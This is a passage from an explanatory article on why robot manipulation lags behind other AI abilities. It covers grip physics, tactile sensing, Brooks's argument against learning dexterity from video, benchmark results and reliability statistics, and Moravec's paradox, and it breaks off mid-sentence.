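When a thumb and finger close on a key, there is no force until they touch it. The force then rises within a fraction of a millimetre, because metal hardly gives way. From that moment, friction holds the key. *The role of skin mechanics in contact force variation* (2026) gives the condition for a grip that doesn't slip:

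L < µ · G

Here *G* is the grip force, which presses into the surface, and *L* is the load force, which pulls along it. The coefficient of friction, µ, is lower for slippery surfaces.

Suppose it takes 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram, to push the key into the lock. The thumb and finger each carry half that load. If the friction coefficient µ is 0.5, each must press with more than 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 newtons, so a grip of 6 newtons holds. If the key is slightly greasy and µ falls to 0.4, the minimum rises to 6.25 newtons and the same grip slips.

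People avoid this by gripping slightly harder than the minimum and adjusting by touch. In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, researchers made an object more slippery while people held it still. They tightened their grip even though the object had not moved, because nerves in their fingertips detected that part of the skin had begun to slip while the rest still held. According to *Hierarchical Human-Inspired Control Strategies for Prosthetic Hands*, such corrections begin about 100 milliseconds after contact. A dropped key falls 5 centimetres in that time, and would fall more than two metres in the 740 milliseconds that π0.7 can take to respond to new images.

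Small errors in position can also change the outcome abruptly. As with π0.7, the controller on many robots pushes harder the further the hand is from its target. In the simplest case, the force is:

F = k · (target position − actual position)

Suppose *k* is 5 newtons per millimetre and the tip of the key is a millimetre too far to one side. The key hits the face of the lock and stops while the target keeps moving forward. Two fingers gripping with 6 newtons each, at a µ of 0.5, can hold the key against a push of 6 newtons. The controller reaches that force when the target is 1.2 millimetres past the face, and the key starts to slide backward through the fingers. Even if the key enters the slot, it won't turn unless it goes in all the way.

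Roboticists have had a partial remedy for more than forty years. They program the arm to behave as if it had a spring and a shock absorber attached, as Quanta Magazine explains. For writing on a whiteboard, they make the spring soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface. If the board is a centimetre closer than expected, an arm with a spring of 0.1 newtons per millimetre presses on it with a force of 1 newton instead of 50. But a spring that soft could not push the key into the lock. The right stiffness depends on the task and the direction, so the method works best when engineers know both in advance.

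### What cameras and simulators miss

A robot's fingers usually hide the place where they touch an object. *TacVLA* (2026) notes that robot models relying on images and language can struggle when something blocks the view or when a task depends on fine contact. Even a clear view would not always show how hard the fingers are pressing, because a metal key looks the same under 5 newtons as under 50. Soft objects show more, since a camera can see a sponge flatten or a towel start to fold.

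In *TouchScale*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information a network can recover from images. They recorded people wearing gloves with pressure sensors, then trained a network to predict the contact from video. On new recordings made with the same kind of glove, the predicted and actual areas of contact had an overlap score of 0.42, where 1 is perfect. The network learned from only about 16 hours of data, so more data might raise the score.

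Simulators can calculate forces, but they need accurate values for friction and stiffness. Many fast simulators treat objects as rigid and model contact at a few points, so they leave out the partial slip that warns a person to grip harder. In the key example, a difference of 0.1 in the coefficient of friction was enough to make the grip slip. Developers can vary the friction during training so that the robot learns to grip firmly enough for every value in the range. This would work for a key, but a grip firm enough to hold the most slippery egg might crush an ordinary one.

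### Brooks's argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against learning dexterity from video. He led a humanoid research group at MIT, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, argued that companies such as Figure and Tesla were collecting the wrong data.

He starts with the successes of machine learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language. Engineers first put the data for these systems into a form suited to human perception, although people often describe the systems as learning everything from raw data. Speech software splits sound into bands of pitch, using methods from telephone research on what listeners need to hear. Image networks are designed to detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture, an idea inspired by studies of the visual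 cortex in cats and monkeys. Writing was already a way of storing language. Touch has no comparable history, because people never developed technology to record, transmit and replay it.

Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes in pressure. Muscles and tendons also sense stretch and tension.

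His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long to light it. She could see the match and still had feeling in the rest of her hand, but neither made up for the numbness in her fingertips.

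Brooks concludes that video of hands leaves out the most important signal, touch. He also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of skill. Most learn which action to take given the current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.

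The match experiment shows that touch matters for people, but it is weaker evidence that it matters for robots. The woman had relied on her fingertips all her life and lost feeling in them just before the test. A robot that never had touch might learn to do the task another way, as π0.5 did when it lit a candle with a match using only cameras and joint readings.

Studies of numbed hands also give mixed results. *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation* cites experiments in which people without touch often dropped objects despite gripping too hard. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, numbing people's fingers changed the timing and forces they used to move eight pegs between a tray and a board. But in *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people lifted a 665-gram object without dropping it or gripping much harder than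 before. They used three or five digits, while the earlier studies mostly tested a two-finger pinch on lighter objects. The researchers suggest that feeling elsewhere in the hand and forearm helped. Fingertip touch therefore seems more important for a delicate pinch than for a steady lift.

### How far robots get without touch

Many chores don't require a delicate pinch. In a passage Brooks quotes, his colleague Benjie Holson points out that folding towels and T-shirts takes little force at the wrist. The gripper only has to open and close, a camera can check its hold on the cloth, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm.

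Teleoperation supports this point. People steering simple grippers with little or no touch feedback fold shirts well enough to produce training data, and in the tests of π0.7, experts folded shirts with unfamiliar industrial arms. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person controls it. If an operator can do a chore using cameras and a gripper, they provide enough information for someone who already knows how cloth behaves. The operator learned that partly through touch, so the robot has to get that knowledge from its training data.

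Robots without touch sensors may also have some information about force. In many newer electric motors, the current is closely proportional to the force, so the motor can serve as a rough force sensor. It can detect a door's resistance, but it can't locate a slip under one edge of a fingertip.

Holson designed a harder test, the "Robot Olympics", with fifteen everyday tasks that an eight-year-old could do. He divided them into five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task, and chose some because he thought existing methods would fail. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported these results from robots with cameras and pincer grippers:

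| Event | Highest medal | Task completed | Obstacle to gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold | Going through a self-closing door | None |
| Laundry | Silver | Turning a sock inside out | Gripper too wide for a shirt sleeve |
| Tools | Gold | Using a key | None |
| Fingertips | Silver | Picking up with a dog-waste bag | Gripper could peel an orange only with a tool |
| Wet and greasy objects | Gold | Washing a greasy pan | None |

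The robots also made a peanut butter sandwich, which the company considers harder than using the key because spreading with a knife takes delicate force. Most tasks required under nine hours of new recordings. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of the steps. A vision-language model trained on the same recordings, but without the company's earlier robot training, never succeeded.

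This is the best evidence against Brooks's position. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) quotes Holson's new view that if vision keeps proving good enough, useful manipulation becomes "a data collection problem—not an invention problem." The magazine overstates the results by reporting that the robots did all the tasks and peeled the orange without tools, which the company's own account contradicts. The company blamed the gripper's shape in both events where the robots missed gold, so better hands could matter as much as better sensing.

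Touch could still improve on a 52% success rate, and the Olympics did not include the tasks where cameras help least. Brooks's example of such a task is reaching into a bag's inner pocket, recognizing the objects by feel and pulling out the right one. He raised it after a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. He thinks her case shows that people can manage without touch, but not that they can do every manual job without it. Handling fragile objects at human speed is another open problem, because robots often avoid large forces by moving slowly.

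### What touch adds

Few robot models have used touch. Nautilus found that none of the major models released through 2024, including Gato, RT-2 and OpenVLA, used it. Early commercial touch sensors cost thousands of dollars and broke easily. MIT researchers invented a newer kind in 2009, which places a camera behind a soft gel. When an object presses on the gel, the gel changes shape, and software reconstructs the contact from the camera's image. Because these sensors record touch as images, existing networks can process the data. But *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) explains that recording touch is slow and wears out the sensors, and that data from different types of sensors is hard to combine.

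*N0-VTLA* (2026) presents a model from teams at NeoteAI and Fudan that takes in touch as well as images and language. It learned from a large collection of robot recordings that included touch, and a later training stage taught it to predict upcoming contact and use the prediction to make fine corrections. On real robots, it came first in all nine tasks. In twenty simulated tasks, it succeeded in an average of 63.8% of attempts, compared with 44.0% for the best competitor. N0-VTLA differed from its competitors in its training as well as its sensors, so touch may not explain all of its lead.

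In a more controlled test, Li and colleagues gave N0-VTLA an extra stage of training on 500 hours of TouchScale recordings, which show people handling objects while wearing pressure-sensing gloves. The model learned to predict touch from video, without copying the people's movements. Its average success rate on four real tasks rose from 22.5% to 57.5%, but only to 30.0% when it trained on a fifth of the recordings. This suggests that robots can make better use of video once they have learned which sensations go with which images.

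The gloves also show that people can now record touch on a useful scale, which weakens one part of Brooks's argument. But each glove has only 880 sensors, about a twentieth of the number of receptors he gives for the hand. The sensors measure pressure into the skin but not the sideways stretching that helps a person detect a slip.

Figure, one of the companies Brooks criticized, added touch to its robots. Helix 02, introduced in January 2026, has fingertip sensors that respond to a weight of three grams, about that of a few paperclips. Figure shows a robot unscrewing a bottle cap, picking a pill out of an organizer, pushing exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe and taking metal parts from a cluttered box. The company gives no success rates. It added palm cameras at the same time, so the videos don't show how much of the improvement came from touch. Figure's later success with towels, toys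 and beds after pretraining on human video suggests that touch data matters less for ordinary chores than for pills and syringes.

### Why running came first

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished, according to *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026). All six took more than two and a half hours. A year later, a robot called Flash navigated by itself and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The human record was 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

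Sprinting improved as fast. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that robots also beat the men's world records in the 400 metres, 1,500 metres and high jump, though under their own rules and conditions.

Running involves much simpler contact than using a key. A runner's feet repeatedly meet a surface that is usually hard, flat and much larger than the foot. The manufacturer can measure the robot's weight and proportions, which stay nearly the same from one run to the next. This leaves fewer unknowns to simulate, and developers can vary those during training. The robot can also recover its balance in much the same way on many different floors, by moving its next foot in the direction it is falling. That next step can make up for a foot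 placed two centimetres off, while an error of that size makes a key miss the lock.

Balance also depends heavily on measurements from inside the robot's own body. The network that keeps Helix 02 upright uses joint readings and the body's motion, but no camera images. It has only 10 million weights and sends commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of human movement. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

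Table tennis demands faster reactions than most household chores, but the contact is again simple. The ball has a standard size and weight and touches the racket for about a thousandth of a second, so the robot mainly has to predict its path and swing on time. In November 2026, two robots in Shanghai kept a rally going for 142 shots, according to Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026). In August, a humanoid had rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. The humanoids at that event tracked the ball through ten cameras mounted around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). A robot in an ordinary home would not have those cameras.

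Robots can also move fast without moving safely. A robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds fell at the padded finish barrier with sparks flying from its waist. In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), UCLA engineer Dennis Hong said the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it about eight times as heavy, so at the same speed its limbs carry about eight times the energy.

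### Doors and laboratory benches

A humanoid robot can outrun Usain Bolt and still have trouble with an unfamiliar door because the door pushes back against the robot. Physical Intelligence's robot got through a particular self-closing door after training for it, but the engineers who told Quanta that doors and stairs remained unsolved meant the ability to handle any door or stairs.

One of them, Scott Kuindersma, doesn't think every useful task needs force control, but he told Quanta Magazine that no useful autonomous humanoid could rely on position control alone. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, said her team was surprised by how far robots could get without sensing force. She still thinks that even an internet-sized collection of recorded positions would probably not be enough.

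Laboratory work includes both easy and very difficult contact. Machines have pipetted liquids for decades, but they fail when a cap sticks or a tube is out of place. Michelle Lee, whose company Medra AI uses general-purpose robots for laboratory work, told Nautilus that a person teaching an assistant might explain that the pipette tip should touch the wall of the container first. A robot has to detect that light contact before it releases the liquid.

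Surgery on a mouse's brain is much harder. Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student at Harvard who has done it hundreds of times, has to fit the anaesthetized animal's head into a metal frame, and an error of a few millimetres ruins the experiment. She then adjusts for the shape of each skull by sight and feel, and says the work would be hard by sight alone. Lee expects Medra to switch to humanoids within three years, but Ken Goldberg calls that "science fiction". When Nautilus pressed her, Lee said full human dexterity would take five to ten years.

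## Measuring reliability: from demonstrations to daily work

Outsiders can't easily judge between forecasts like Lee's and Goldberg's, because they know general-purpose robots mainly from videos that companies publish. Newman (2026) notes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that people can try, and tells readers to ignore demonstration videos. A clip may show the only success in 100 attempts. The company may have arranged the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't handle, or edited the footage to make the robot look faster and more reliable.

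A robot that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A video of that one success could look the same as a video of a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, so it shows that the robot can do the task but not how reliably. If a person is steering, it doesn't show that the robot can do the task on its own. Black (2026) writes in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* that someone with a remote control is usually behind the staged dances and backflips. Newman thinks public contests are more useful because they make it harder to show only the best attempts.

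### Long tasks and long trials

If a chore has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of finishing is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

To finish 99% of 30-step chores, a robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.97% of the time, so a robot can look competent for most of a chore and still seldom complete it. In the simulated tests in *X2Real* (2026), DreamZero, the predecessor of Dream-1, completed 4.85% of familiar tabletop tasks but scored 34.2 for partial progress.

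Real steps aren't independent, and multiplying their success rates is too pessimistic for a robot that can recover. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time and the robot gets one retry per step. Both tries fail only 1% of the time, so the chance of finishing ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. But a retry only helps if the robot notices that it failed and the failure was harmless.

Proving high reliability takes many trials. If a robot's true success rate is 99%, it will get through *n* trials without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5%, the usual statistical threshold, at

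n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

so a company needs about 300 flawless trials to support a claim of at least 99%. A single failure raises the requirement to about 473. The shortcut for flawless runs, known as the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the failure rate the company wants to rule out. By that rule, a claim of 99.9% takes 3,000 trials. At two minutes each, including the time to put everything back, that is 100 hours of testing for one task in one set of conditions.

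### How to run a fair trial

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), the Toyota Research Institute tested large behaviour models, which are robot policies trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team trained the models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own recordings of more than 500 tasks, and fine-tuned copies for particular tasks. It then compared each copy with a policy trained from scratch on that task alone.

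The team ran its real-world trials in bundles. Each policy in a bundle made one attempt from the same starting arrangement. Before each attempt, the person running the trial laid a picture of the intended scene over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. That person did not know which policy was in control, and so could not favour one. The policies ran in random order to guard against gradual changes, such as fading daylight, that would put a policy at a disadvantage if it always went last.

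Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts and disagreed with the evaluators about success in 2.3% of cases.

Each policy attempted each real task 50 times in each set of conditions. With 50 attempts, the margin of error for a policy that succeeds half the time is about 14 percentage points either way. Comparing several policies also makes it more likely that some difference will appear significant by chance, so the team divided the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Three policies require three pairwise comparisons, which lowers the threshold for each to about 1.7%.

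The fine-tuned generalists beat the single-task policies across all tasks together, but the results on individual tasks were less decisive. Of 16 familiar simulated tasks, the generalist was clearly better on only 3 in normal conditions, but on 10 when the team altered the conditions. A generalist fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations for setting a breakfast table, a task absent from pretraining, did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them. Without fine-tuning, the generalist had no overall advantage even on familiar tasks. After the trials, the team discovered an error in how it had prepared the pretraining data, which may have contributed to the generalist's weak results without fine-tuning.

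The team chose tasks hard enough to bring success rates near 50%, because that makes differences between policies easier to detect. It cautions that changing the starting positions or the number of demonstrations can raise or lower an absolute success rate. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the conditions.

### Public benchmarks and the price of generality

Benchmarks fix those conditions for everyone. Table30, run by the testing platform RoboChallenge, consists of thirty tabletop tasks on real robot arms. *DM0* (2026) presents a model that succeeded 62.0% of the time when its developers trained a separate version for each task, and 37.3% when a single version had to do them all. Both kinds of version share their earlier training, so the 25-point gap is close to a direct measure of how much success is lost when one version handles every task. Better models can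 reduce that loss. In the one-model category, Alibaba's model in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reached 45%. 许 (2026) reports in *榜单之外* that the best result in any category rose from just over 40% to nearly 70% in Table30's first year.

*RoboDojo* has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones for two-armed robots. In July 2026, the best of 30 models succeeded in 8.8% of simulated attempts, while expert operators controlling the same arms in virtual reality succeeded in 76.0%. On real robots, the best model, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, while the operators never failed. DM0 failed all 180 of its real attempts. RoboDojo's organizers had trained it on 100 demonstrations per task, whereas DM0's developers had prepared it for Table30. The same model can evidently do well or fail completely, depending on the tasks and who adapts it.

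许 describes a Shanghai contest that tested this directly. Fifteen teams had 48 hours to adapt the same open model, Ant Group's LingBot-VLA 2.0, to the same type of robot. One of the top three teams found that a model trained only on the official recordings succeeded about 10% of the time. Over seven rounds of testing and retraining, the team added more than 700 recordings, including new human demonstrations aimed at the failures. Another team added over a hundred recordings that matched the test poorly, and its later results never beat its first round.

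By late October, the top entry on RoboDojo's official simulation leaderboard had reached 68.9%. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives GPT-6 Astra 14 basic tools. The model had no robot demonstrations to learn from. At each turn it writes a short program, which might outline a cup in a camera image, calculate the cup's position and move the gripper there. It succeeded 69.9% of the time in the team's own tests. An agent that RoboDojo's organizers built with the same model had managed only 22.5%, so the tools made a large difference.

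An AI agent drafted about a page of notes per task from earlier runs, and a person checked them. Adding these notes raised the success rate to 85.0%. That is higher than the human operators' score, but the simulator pauses while Astra reasons, and Gao and colleagues ran fewer episodes than the official test requires. On real two-armed robots, their system succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts at nine tasks. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from objects slipping out of the gripper, which written advice cannot prevent.

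RoboCasa365 covers 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, according to *CheckVLA* (2026). Its standard test uses 50 of them: 18 single skills, 16 sequences that appear in the training data and 16 that don't. The success rates below include those of *ZimaBlue* (2026), a world action model, and Awomo-0.5I, which led the leaderboard before HexaShell:

| System | Single skills | Familiar sequences | Unfamiliar sequences | Overall |
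|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 16.9% |
| ZimaBlue | 78.1% | 50.4% | 16.5% | 49.5% |
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.5% | 58.8% | 45.2% | 64.4% |
| HexaShell without notes | 65.6% | 50.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| HexaShell with notes | 91.1% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 85.6% |

The first three systems do much worse on unfamiliar sequences. HexaShell without notes does not, because it learned none of the sequences from demonstrations and has to work out every one. It is weaker than Awomo-0.5I at single skills but better at combining them in new ways. When HexaShell uses notes, the "unfamiliar" label means little, because the notes draw on earlier attempts at the same tasks. Scores have risen quickly. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. That model raised the record from 46.6% to 57.6% during 2026, and both Awomo-0.5I and HexaShell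 have since scored higher.

### GEN-1 and the meaning of 99%

Generalist AI announced GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, in April 2026. According to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), the company trained it on half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices, then adapted it to each task with about an hour of robot data. Its average success rate on the selected tasks was 99%, compared with 64% for the previous model, GEN-0, and 19% for models without pretraining. GEN-1 assembled a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took about 34.

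The company also showed long unbroken runs, which are much better evidence than short clips. By the rule of three, they support these minimum success rates:

| Task | Successes in a row | Supported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 96.5% |
| Packing phones | over 100 | 97.0% |
| Folding boxes | over 200 | 98.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | over 200 | 98.5% |
| Packing blocks | over 1,800 | 99.8% |

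The calculation assumes that the company decided the length of each run in advance. If it picked the longest run from many hours of work, the figures are too high. Even so, a robot with a true success rate of 99% would have almost no chance of packing 1,800 sets of blocks in a row, so GEN-1 is probably better than 99% at that task.

Generalist AI acknowledges that GEN-1 can't do every task and that some uses need a success rate above 99%. A robot that folds a box every 12.1 seconds and fails once in 100 attempts will fail about every 20 minutes, or about 24 times in an eight-hour shift. A worker who looks after several machines could put up with this if each failure only spoils a piece of cardboard, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in a robot that handles medicines.

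GEN-1's 99% reliability was also measured on selected tasks, after specific training for each one. Success rates were much lower on unseen tasks (60 to 80% for π0.7) and in unfamiliar homes (56% for Helix 2.5).

### What customers are paying for

Agility Robotics, which makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit, listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish some of its business figures. Black reports that it has contracts worth $300 million to supply 1,000 robots for three years, or $100,000 per robot per year. He contrasts this with the $125,000 of materials in each previous-generation robot. That comparison makes the business look worse than it is, since a robot would bring in $300,000 over its contract. However, the company also has to assemble, maintain and support each robot.

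If a Digit robot works 4,000 hours a year, it costs the customer $25 an hour, so every hour it needs help matters. The first customers will get the new model in the first half of 2027 and are buying it for a narrow set of jobs, such as feeding machines and moving items into and out of containers. When the robot encounters a safety problem it can't interpret, it puts down its load and squats. This is sensible in a warehouse but would be of little use in other tasks, such as helping someone carry a sofa upstairs.

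Robot.com's R-noid, a humanoid on wheels, packs orders, loads boxes and tidies counters. By June 2026, the company had placed nearly 40 with about a dozen customers, according to 刘 (2026) in *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人*. Setting one up takes 8 to 12 weeks. Staff visit the site to decide which tasks the robot can do, record up to 50 hours of data per task there, and fine-tune the model. Robot.com still expects only about 70% autonomy at first, with remote operators doing the rest. If that means 70% of working time, each operator could cover about three robots, provided the robots rarely need help at the same time. Using remote operators lets a company sell a robot long before it can work reliably alone, and the operators' work can become training data.

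Physical Intelligence, which is developing R-noid's model with Robot.com, had no revenue in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) adds that a rival, Skild AI, said its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. One company's lack of revenue therefore doesn't mean that nobody will pay for robot software. But investors are valuing Physical Intelligence on what they expect its models to do, so its valuation is poor evidence of what the models do now.

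Physical Intelligence has begun to let other businesses adapt its models. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes an autonomous wheel loader filling dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah, and a robot arm whose developers had it smoothing metal parts after four days of work. In each case the developers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it and use its failures to decide what to record next. A general model shortens this process, but developers still have to repeat it for every job.

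### Driving: one physical skill made reliable

Self-driving cars show how far engineers can take a single skill. Google began its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Black notes that autonomous trucks now operate on highways too. Driving is dangerous and unpredictable, but the car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and the goal is to touch nothing except the road. A company can also map a city in advance and refuse trips outside it.

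Driverless cars must meet a far higher standard of proof than robots that fold boxes. The United States has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. By the statistical rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover roughly 250 million miles without a death to support a claim that it is at least that safe. That would take 2,500 cars two years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. Taxis can gather this evidence while earning money, because every trip is the same kind of task. A household robot divides its time among hundreds of chores, so it gathers evidence about each much more slowly.

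### Is the lag closing?

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, compared progress across domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It estimated the length of the tasks a system could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. In software and mathematics, that length was doubling every few months, while for Tesla's driving software it took well over a year to double, which suggests the gap was widening.

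The newer robot results are harder to place on METR's scale, but failure rates give a rough idea of the pace of improvement. On Table30, the best system's failure rate roughly halved in a year, from a little under 60% to a little over 30%. Reaching 99% success would take roughly five more halvings, or five years at that pace. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, failures fell from 91% to 31% in under four months, about one and a half halvings. On the tasks Generalist AI selected, they fell from 36% to 1% in five months, more than five halvings. Robots are improving fastest where developers can train for a particular task, or where a simulator gives the model time to reason.

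Progress in language models now also raises robot scores directly, as HexaShell's results with Astra show, but the improvement is very uneven. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid, with five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, including every test episode that involved playing a toy piano, using an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

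The same month, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). The test is set in workplaces, and its jobs include making milk tea, brewing coffee and working as a cashier.

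## Explanations of the lag: Moravec's paradox and its critics

A model that can prove theorems but can't make milk tea fits a pattern roboticists noticed decades ago. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, quotes the passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, and argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful.

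Moravec's remark reflected laboratory results. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. According to *The Universal Robot*, the programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, had worked on one of these block-building robots. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he recalled that it needed hundreds of small programs. One difficulty was stopping the robot from reusing blocks that were already in its tower. People avoid this mistake without thinking, and Minsky didn't know how. He concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

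Minsky's remark explains why the difficulty came as a surprise. People who can't observe the steps of a skill underestimate how many there are, and they can't program those steps either.

### A billion years of practice

Moravec attributed the lag to evolution. He argued that animals have been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, people find mathematics hard because their brains have had little time to adapt to it, not because it is especially difficult in itself.

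A skill's evolutionary age can't fully explain the lag. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that natural selection must also have strongly rewarded improvement. An unusually good communicator gains little if the rest of its species can't understand it, whereas an animal with better eyesight benefits immediately.

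Erdil also suggests that walking looks easy because people judge difficulty partly by how much the best performers differ from everyone else. A top mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, but nearly all healthy adults walk about equally well because natural selection has removed most of the variation.

However, evolution can pass on only a limited amount of information. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes. A brain has around 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would take up 250,000 times as much space. Genes therefore can't specify every connection, but they can specify the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some instincts. If these give people their advantage, engineers could catch up by finding better learning methods, or by using far more data to make up for worse ones.

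In December 2024, Erdil forecast that AI would take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The forecast has held up well so far, but it is only weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation, because anyone who blamed the lag on a shortage of robot data would have predicted much the same order.

### The retina calculation

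Moravec also thought that computers were simply too slow. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers mostly used machines that carried out about a million instructions a second. To estimate how many a brain's work would require, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, whose function was well understood. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

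1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain would need

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The second step is much less certain than the first, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that *Mind Children* gave a figure ten times lower because he had scaled up by number of neurons instead of by volume.

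Erdil reaches a similar range with a different calculation. If 100 trillion connections each fire between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, which he compares to a single H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, or ten times Moravec's figure. A 1998 computer instruction isn't exactly equivalent to a multiplication on a graphics chip, but the tenfold margin allows for some difference.

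Moravec expected this much computing power in a $1,000 computer by about 2030, and an H100 costs far more. But price can't explain why a research robot with access to several such chips still fails to load a dishwasher. Either computing power was never the only obstacle, or the brain needs much more of it than Moravec thought. The second possibility is hard to rule out because he extrapolated his estimate for the whole brain from the retina.

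A lack of computing power held robots back, and to some extent it still does. RT-2 was too slow for quick movements, and GPT-6.2 Sol played Grand Theft Auto V much better when the game paused for it to reason. Faster chips would help with these delays, but they wouldn't give a robot knowledge of how a greasy pan behaves.

### How leaving out tasks creates a paradox

Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is, and they tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts.

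Suppose there are 100 tasks, divided evenly:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 25 (*a*) | 25 (*b*) |
| **Hard for people** | 25 (*c*) | 25 (*d*) |

For a table like this, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is

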